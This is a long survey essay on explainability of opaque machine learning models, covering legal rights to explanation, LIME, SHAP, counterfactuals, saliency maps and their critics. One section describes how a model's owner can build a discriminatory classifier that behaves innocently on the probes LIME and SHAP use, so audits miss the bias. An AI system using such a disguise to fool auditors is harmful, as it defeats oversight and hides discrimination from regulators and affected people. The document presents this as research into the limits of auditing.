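Parts of his argument seem to demand more than records of purpose and data. He wants evidence that a decision is based on relevant features and, where possible, how much each feature contributed. Such records cannot supply this, though experiments on the model might. He also compares a community that relies on opaque models to someone who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. Such a person is less self-determining than one who understands why the same choices were right. If the comparison is fair, a community that relies on opaque models lacks some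 self-determination even when its records are complete.

Lazar also replies to Alex London's argument that in medicine a treatment that works better is preferable to one that doctors can explain. He answers that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually share their doctors' aims and have reason to trust them. Those conditions are often absent when institutions use models to govern. For instance, if a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

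Explanations may also shift power towards whoever has to interpret them. *Beyond transparency* raises this objection to both disclosure and counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have altered a decision. The same worry applies to Vredenburgh's free experts, although a caseworker on the applicant's side is surely better than none.

### Kroll's reply

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll had already argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that focusing on the model's workings makes it too easy for its owners to avoid responsibility. He points out that people chose the system's purpose, decided how to measure success and judged the results good enough to use, and that others can demand to see their reasons. He calls it malpractice to deploy a system that is inadequate for its purpose, and regards inscrutability as a choice by those in control.

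He gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. People who dress well may tend to have higher incomes, but their clothes do not make them creditworthy, so reviewers should reject the model however well it predicts. They can decide this from the design documents, the tests and the model's results in use, without tracing its calculation.

Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation because an account of one person's result does not show how a system treats whole groups, and because people tend to believe a plausible explanation from a computer even when the result is wrong. *Enslaving the Algorithm* similarly warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which people who are already overburdened with protecting their own data receive information that does little to help them.

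Kroll's diagnosis fits IMPACT and Robodebt well, but the pneumonia case only partly supports it. Asking about purpose and data does reveal the general danger, because the records came from patients whom doctors had already treated according to their apparent risk. But the project's researchers, who were careful and knew about the asthma problem, still did not recognise the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. Design documents can miss such problems because they record only the assumptions that designers know they are making.

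### The law

American credit law requires lenders who refuse an applicant to give the "principal reasons", as Vredenburgh notes. Kroll traces the notices that applicants receive to two statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An executive at the scoring company FICO gave Weinberger an example of such a reason, that the applicant had been late with credit card payments eight times in the past year. To give this reason truthfully, the lender has to know which factors lowered the score. This requires knowing more than the model's purpose and data, but much less than its mechanism.

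Employers have had more latitude. Vredenburgh wrote in 2022 that US discrimination law requires an employer to justify a hiring practice once there is statistical evidence against it. Regulators compare each group's hiring rate with that of the most successful group and, as a rule of thumb, treat a ratio below about 80% as a warning. A firm that hired 50% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants would have a ratio of 70%. It would then have to explain the practice as a whole.

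In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the regulation created a right to one.

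The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The court held that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty.

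An intelligible explanation can also be false. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit was very good, although its system had judged her unable to afford the €10. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check the explanation. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and that the EU court found this general exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. If disclosure would reveal a real trade secret, the remedy is closed proceedings, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The customer may then have to rely on an official to check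 the explanation for her.

The GDPR's rules apply only to solely automated decisions, so an institution may fall outside them if an employee has a real part in each one. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, published by Tech Policy Press, lists these rules beside Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Article 86 covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even when a person makes the final choice. Someone adversely affected can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank can describe the system's role from its own procedures. But if its staff nearly always follow the system's score, the bank can hardly state the main elements of a refusal without finding out what determined the score.

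## Explaining a prediction after the fact: methods, defences and criticism since 2016

When a bank uses a large neural network to score credit, its staff cannot tell from the network's weights why an applicant was refused, so they usually turn to a post-hoc explanation. Most methods for producing one alter the inputs, record how the output changes and summarise the pattern in a readable form, without examining the network's internal steps.

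### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be almost straight near one point.

Suppose a network has classified an email as spam. LIME first represents the email in a form a person can follow, in this case a list of its words. It then makes several thousand copies with random words deleted, runs the network on each copy and records the spam probabilities. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of a few words to those probabilities, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. A weight of +0.3 on "lottery" would mean that, among copies close to the original, the word raised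 the spam probability by about 0.3.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f* is the network, *x* the original case, *z* an altered copy, and *z*′ the record of which words the copy keeps. The closeness weight πₓ(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. L therefore measures how badly *g* matches the network near *x*, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words.

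For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged two limits. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because every patch is sepia. And if the network's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will match it. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the network's output on the altered copies and showing users the result.

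Their best evidence for LIME came from a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out posts had the same quirk, so testing on them could not reveal the problem, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. LIME's explanation was imperfect, but it was enough to show that the classifier would fail on other data.

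### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions, with the inputs as the players. Their method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction, as if nothing were known about the person. It then adds the person's inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because an input may move it further when it comes late than when it comes early, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

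φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The total number of inputs is *n*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the *n* inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

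Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions.

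For a weighted sum with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. The earlier scoring rule was 1 + 0.2 × (prior convictions) − 0.05 × (age). If the average defendant is 35 and has one conviction, a 25-year-old with three convictions gets Shapley values of 0.2 × 2 = +0.4 for convictions and −0.05 × (−10) = +0.5 for age. If the comparison group were other 25-year-olds, the Shapley value for age would be zero. The rule and the defendant are the same in both calculations, so readers need to know the comparison group to interpret a Shapley value.

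Computing exact values for a model with many inputs takes too long, so programs estimate them from samples. The calculation also requires predictions for a person with some inputs missing. Programs commonly fill the gaps with other people's values, as though the inputs were independent. This can create a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment, for whom the model's output may be meaningless. *v*(*S*) can be defined in several ways, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that these differ in faithfulness and that some can produce explanations that contradict established knowledge of the subject.

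### Shapley values as advice

Two hypothetical models predict a patient's risk from two factors, A and B. In one model the factors strengthen each other, and in the other their effects simply add up.

| Predicted risk | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 10% |
| A alone | 20% | 28% |
| B alone | 14% | 22% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value of A | 18 points | 18 points |
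| Shapley value of B | 12 points | 12 points |
| Risk after removing B from a patient with both | 20% | 28% |

In the interacting model, A adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 26 if it comes second (from 14% to 40%), for an average of 18. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 12. In the additive model, A adds 18 and B adds 12 in either order.

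A patient with both factors gets the same explanation from both models. If she reads "B: 12 points" as the benefit of removing B, she will be right about the additive model. In the interacting model, removing B would lower her predicted risk by 20 points, and would lower it by only 4 for a patient with B alone. The Shapley values divide the 30 points fairly between the factors, but nobody can work out the effect of a particular change from them.

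The problem arises because the interacting model adds 16 points only when both factors are present, and Shapley's method splits those points equally between the two. The additive pneumonia model instead showed pairs of variables separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that scores for single inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups of inputs can succeed.

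An attribution also may not show whether increasing an input would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose two models use only blood pressure, and both give a patient with a reading of 150 a risk of 30%, against an average of 10%. Because blood pressure is the only input, its Shapley value in both models is the whole difference, +20 points. But at 150, predicted risk might be rising with blood pressure in one model and falling in the other, so a slightly lower reading would reduce the predicted risk in the first model and increase it in the second.

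Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and which score each input separately when the model is purely additive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is common for images, are both such methods. If a model is as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a person who relies only on these scores can, in the worst case, do no better than guess whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. A score of zero also does not show that the model ignores an input. A study of clinical trials had made a similar inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

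The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not establish how often SHAP misleads people in practice. But Bilodeau and his co-authors also found failures on eight standard datasets. To find out what a particular change would do, they recommend simply making the change and running the model again, many times if necessary.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would have altered the model's result. If *x* is the case and *d* measures distance, the method searches for the *x*′ with the lowest *d*(*x*, *x*′) for which the model gives a different result.

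The 25-year-old with three convictions scored 0.35, and the rule predicts a new offence for any score above zero. With one conviction he would have scored −0.05, and at 32 he would have scored exactly zero. Either change would have reversed the prediction, but he can't make either one before his hearing. The rule does not determine which change is smaller, because that depends on how many years of age count as much as one conviction.

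Such explanations suit the way people ask for reasons. Drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that why-questions are usually contrastive. An applicant refused by a bank typically wants to know why it said no rather than yes, and what would change its answer.

Counterfactuals also distinguish the two models that Shapley values could not tell apart. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. For a patient with both factors, removing B would bring her predicted risk below 25% in the interacting model but not in the additive one. Anyone with access to the models can check this by running them on her case with B removed.

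That makes a counterfactual easy to verify, but it covers only one of many possible changes, and it describes the model rather than the patient's actual risk. Someone using the unrepaired pneumonia model could correctly have told a patient that her predicted risk would have been lower if she had had asthma, but no doctor would treat that as medical advice.

### Saliency maps that survive a ruined network

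For photographs, developers often use a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that matter to a result. The basic version uses the gradient ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, which measures how much the score *S* for a label such as "melanoma" would change if pixel *xᵢ* changed slightly. Raw gradients look noisy, so researchers have developed variants. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph.

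People tended to judge saliency maps by eye. A map that highlighted the bird in a picture of a bird seemed to show that the network had recognised the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a better test. If a map reflects what a network has learned, then replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested explanation methods by replacing the weights of trained networks, including the large image classifier Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. Basic gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers were randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird in a test image remained visible after several layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values soon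 lost any correlation with the original.

A second experiment used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the false labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned what digits look like. Some saliency maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained network, so people had been mistaking an object's outline for evidence about the network.

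Despite this result, Guided Backpropagation can still be useful for some purposes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested it on images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The method picked out the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network. Whether it passes therefore depends on the images, so a saliency method intended for X-rays needs to be tested on X-rays.

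### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

Saliency maps had misled people by accident, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how the owner of a biased model could deliberately make its explanations look innocent. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases that often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved harmlessly on the artificial ones.

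The researchers used three datasets: 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and about 1,000 German loan applicants. The underlying models used race alone for the first two and gender alone for the loans. The researchers then checked which input LIME and SHAP ranked first on the held-out 10% of cases.

| Data | Cases where LIME put a harmless input first | Cases where SHAP moved race or gender from first place |
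|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

Disguising the models from SHAP changed some of their predictions. They agreed with the original biased models on 91%, 75% and 80% of the held-out cases, in the table's order, whereas those disguised from LIME agreed on all of them. SHAP was also harder to mislead when the disguise used two harmless inputs. The attack then worked on 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities.

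This experiment concerns deliberate deception, so it gives a developer little reason to distrust LIME when she is debugging her own model. A regulator has more reason for distrust, because a company that expects an audit with LIME or SHAP has a motive to pass it, and could do so while using a discriminatory model on every real applicant. An auditor could detect this by comparing the model's decisions for real people of different races, which requires no post-hoc explanation.

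### When explanations disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope the results match. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 practitioners said they had often encountered conflicting explanations. One described a loan denial in which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while another indicated that it had made refusal less likely.

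Krishna and his co-authors then compared six methods. On a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. On a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001 over single pixels.

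Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the two-input scoring rule, one more conviction changes the score by 0.2 and one more year of age by only 0.05, so a gradient method ranks convictions above age. SHAP ranks age first, because it gave the 25-year-old +0.4 for convictions and +0.5 for age. Both rankings are correct, since the gradient measures the effect of a small change to his record, while SHAP measures the effect of his differences from the average defendant. The experiments fit this explanation. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

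Practitioners mostly did not resolve conflicts in this way. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A bank with conflicting explanations could choose whichever one sounds best to the customer.

### Measuring faithfulness in 2026

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds good to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model made its prediction. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes the two and describes the usual way to measure faithfulness. Researchers mask the words that an explanation marks as important and see how much the prediction changes. If it barely changes, the explanation probably picked the wrong words. But masked text is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the masking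 itself. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the masked words, but then they are testing a different model.

In recent measurements, SHAP and LIME did much better than chance but were far from reliable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied both to collections of models that predicted about equally well. On California house prices, its rank-based faithfulness score averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, compared with about zero expected for random explanations. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, the scores fell to 0.29 and 0.31. An analyst could reasonably use the house-price explanations as a rough guide, but the wine rankings would often put the wrong chemical first.

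*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by altering the features directly and comparing the effects with SHAP's scores. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 when they came from a linear model and 0.28 when they came from a small neural network. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear model's plain weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP's failure on direction is of a kind that Bilodeau's theorem allows, and it matters most to people who want advice, since they have to know which way to change a feature.

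### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for building interpretable models, partly on the grounds that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people usually cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

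Even an explanation that matched all of a model's predictions could misdescribe how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, a rule that cites race could reproduce many of the scores but misdescribe how COMPAS produced them.

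She makes a similar complaint about saliency maps. In one of her examples, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin's remaining objections are practical. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the formula would notice this and adjust for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. COMPAS also uses so many inputs that data-entry errors are likely. If each of some 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A post-hoc explanation would fix neither problem and would add a second model that might also be faulty.

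These criticisms matter more if interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team found mistakes in the data partly because they could read the models, and after they corrected these mistakes, the most accurate models were simple ones. The pneumonia results also support her view.

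These cases show that the trade-off is not inevitable, which is strictly all Rudin claims, but they are weaker evidence about how often it occurs. Reoffending is hard for anyone to predict, so two models may tie there only because both have reached the low limit of what can be predicted. On Breiman's hepatitis data, by contrast, a random forest beat a readable regression by about five percentage points. Rudin restricts her claim mainly to data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. For photographs, which can't be reduced to a few rules about pixels, she accepts that deep networks brought major gains, and she hopes to build some interpretability into them.

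Simple-looking models can mislead too. Zachary Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a single weight can be easy to misread. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Rudin's advice removes the question of whether the explanation matches the model, but the reader still has to work out whether the model is accurate about the world.

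Even so, a bank whose data are a table of incomes and payment histories has good reason to try an interpretable model first.

### Explanations as simplified scientific models

Mittelstadt and his co-authors accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations and compare them with approximations in science. Engineers use Newton's physics every day, and can do so safely because they know it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. Similarly, an expert who knows the range over which a LIME explanation holds can use it to answer "what if" questions without running the network.

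In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher develops the comparison between explanation models and scientists' idealised models. He argues that idealised models also misrepresent their subjects on purpose, yet people gain real understanding from them, partly because the models leave out what does not matter. This is his reply to critics who objected that a separate explanation model works quite differently from the original and so can offer only a rationalisation.

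This is a good reply to Rudin's claim that an explanation has to be wrong. An account can leave out most of a model and still be right about the part someone needs, as the counterfactual about the hospital's 25% line was. It is a weaker reply to the experiments, because physicists found the limits of Newton's theory by measurement, while a LIME explanation usually comes without a statement of where it stops working. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves complain that the field generally avoids testing its approximations, and warn that a lay person who does not know the limits may be misled.

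They also give an example of what a list of weights leaves out. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings concludes that it is a bee. If she hears instead that it has three wings, she will suppose that it is a bee that has lost one. If it has two, she may decide that it is a fly, and she will think of a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A single number for the importance of wings cannot capture how her conclusion depends on the number of wings and legs.

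### Explanations as reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, John Zerilli (2022) defends post-hoc explanations by comparing them with the explanations people accept from one another. A council can justify a ban on tall buildings in a sentence or two about protecting local parks, without anyone asking to scan the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human office, an explanation in terms of reasons should usually be enough too. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules.

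Zerilli requires an explanation to be brief enough to grasp and to predict what the system will do with new inputs clearly better than chance. His favourite example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies, which LIME showed was relying on snow in the background. "There was snow, so it is a wolf" is short, predicts the classifier's other mistakes, and is enough for anyone to reject the classifier's reasoning.

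This answers the complaint that post-hoc explanations are incomplete, since human reasons are incomplete too. It also gives people a way to reject bad explanations. Slack's disguised models would fail Zerilli's test if someone used the innocent explanation to predict decisions about real defendants, because those decisions depended on race. Zerilli says that people can safely assume good faith with machines because machines have no hidden motives. But their owners may have hidden motives, so it is essential to check explanations against real cases.

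His reply to Rudin about race is less convincing. He grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It would predict them only while race and criminal history were correlated. For a Black defendant with no record, it would probably give the wrong answer, and a lawyer who relied on it would challenge the wrong thing. Shapley values can fail the test too, since "B: 12 points" did not predict what would happen without B.

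Zerilli accepts that some cases need more than reasons. Engineers repairing a malfunction need to know about the mechanism. When a model relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of, people may know the reason for its prediction and still be unable to tell whether that reason is good.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) disputes the comparison with human reasons. It identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to support due process, to respect the people involved as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A judge who has to write down her reasons may think harder and change her mind, whereas a network's output is already fixed when LIME runs. The paper concludes that explanations for the people affected serve only the last purpose well, which is dangerous if the explanation is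 persuasive and wrong.

They are right about the individual decision, but explanations can improve later ones. Developers who saw "Posting" at the top of LIME's list could fix the classifier before anyone used it. This benefit depends on the developers, so an explanation sent to a rejected applicant does not provide it.

### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends post-hoc methods only for science, where researchers can check what an explanation suggests. Oh accepts much of the critics' case, including recent proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both readable and faithful. He argues that an explanation can still be justified if researchers state its limits and test its implications against evidence, a condition he calls bounded factivity.

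His example is a 2024 study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in sections of human pancreas. Biologists have usually focused on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. Attribution maps also highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The team then measured the distances and found that the clusters lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

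The measurement makes this defence stronger than the others against the evidence of unfaithfulness, because the distances in the tissue would be the same even if the maps had misrepresented the network. For the same reason, the study does little to show that the maps were faithful, though they were useful for suggesting where to look.

Oh also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so she cannot object to simplification as such. That is fair, but a post-hoc explanation adds a second simplification, and both can introduce errors. Oh admits that he relies on a single case study and has no measure of how tight the bounds on an explanation should be.

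His condition is easier to meet in a laboratory, where researchers can measure tissue, than at a bank, where a customer who has been refused a loan has nothing comparable to measure. If the bank says her income was the reason, she could ask it to run the model again with a higher income and show her the result.

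## Relying on tested performance instead of explanation, from 2018

A customer who asks her bank to run its model again with a higher income entered can learn something useful without anyone explaining how the model works. Several philosophers think that thorough enough testing can justify relying on opaque models in general. They draw many examples from medicine, where doctors have often known that a treatment worked long before they knew why.

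### Treatments nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued against requiring explanations from medical models, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a load because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Medical knowledge is much less complete, so a doctor's recommendation often rests almost entirely on evidence that a treatment works.

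London also argued that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who received beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who did not.

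London concluded that hospitals should treat a model much as they treat a drug. Developers should state its intended task, test it on several different sets of patients, and compare it with current care in a trial that measures what happens to patients. A hospital that prefers a less accurate model because people can follow it will miss some diagnoses, and London would accept those misses only with evidence of a benefit that makes up for them.

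This history shows that a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a treatment works, so an explanation cannot replace a trial. Knowing the true mechanism may still be useful after the trial. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a hospital can change a model's inputs within a week by changing which tests doctors order or how they record them, while lithium acts on much the same bodies as it did fifty years ago.

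Boris Babic, Theodoros Evgeniou and colleagues also preferred clinical trials to explanations in 2021. Evgeniou told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black-box algorithms were "by far the best AI model in terms of accuracy in medical imaging", although early research had found little difference on simpler datasets. Unlike an accuracy figure, a trial can test the doctors and the model together, which matters because an accurate warning does no good if doctors ignore it. But a trial takes time, and if the developer updates the model in the meantime, the results apply to the old version.

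Maya Krishnan argues more generally in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people can pursue the aims behind it in other ways. For instance, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing models' decisions across groups, including those of the disguised models that fooled LIME and SHAP. This works well for problems someone has thought to look for, but less well for surprises like the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia model.

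### Signs of reliability

If people are to trust a process because it is reliable, they need some way to tell that it is. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek set out a version of reliabilism for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
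- Robustness analysis. If several different models give the same result, it is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Traditional reliabilists do not require people to show that the processes they rely on are reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to be able to give reasons for trusting the procedures they use to verify those processes. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

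Learned models are harder to verify because nobody has written down the equations that a trained network is supposed to solve. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept that some of the indicators need adjusting but defend the general approach for medicine. Like Rudin, they object that a second program that explains an opaque one needs its own grounds for trust, though this objection does not apply to interpretable models. They are somewhat inconsistent about transparency, saying that reliability does not require it and later calling it necessary but not sufficient for reliability. Their position is easier to defend if transparency is treated as one more useful indicator of reliability.

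A high test score is not enough on this view either. *Beyond transparency* discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network's AUC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original score did not come from overfitting.

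Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the photographs contain no information about either. He now sorts his indicators into three groups: technical performance, sound use of scientific concepts and methods, and scrutiny by the wider research community. The face classifier had good technical performance but failed on sound use of scientific concepts and methods.

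The case supports Durán's view that people can judge a model without examining its weights. It also shows that he relies on much more than testing, because somebody has to know enough about crime to see that a face is the wrong kind of evidence. Critics who care more about people understanding the subject than understanding the weights may not disagree with him much.

Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result does not determine what to do. Suppose a model correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors, both concerned for the baby's safety, might respond differently: one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. More accurate predictions would reduce the number of babies in this position, but doctors and parents would still have to weigh the two risks.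 *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* extends the same approach to other people with a stake in a system, including the public, and holds that they cannot responsibly assume the system's results are correct.

### Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the process by which a judge or a doctor reaches a decision. The reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations, yet people usually accept them. London makes a similar point about experienced clinicians, who adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using judgement that their colleagues often cannot reconstruct.

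But a patient can tell her doctor something that is not in her file and ask whether it matters, which is harder to do with a model. Doctors also make different mistakes, so a second opinion often catches an error, whereas a thousand hospitals that use the same model may all make the same one.

These differences are good reasons to demand more evidence about a widely used model than about a single doctor, but they do not show that the evidence has to be an explanation, since more testing might be enough. Another way to remove a double standard is to ask more of people. London notes that a program's accuracy is easier to measure than a clinician's. A hospital that tested both on the same cases might find that it had been trusting its clinicians on little evidence.

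### What a positive result means

Even with a good record of a model's performance, people have to work out what it implies about a particular result. Suppose a test has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it is positive for 90% of people with an illness, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it is negative for 95% of people without the illness. A clinic gives the test to 10,000 people.

| | 1% are ill | 10% are ill |
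|---|---|---|
| People with the illness | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct positives | 90 | 900 |
| False positives | 495 | 450 |
| All positives | 585 | 1,350 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 15% | 67% |
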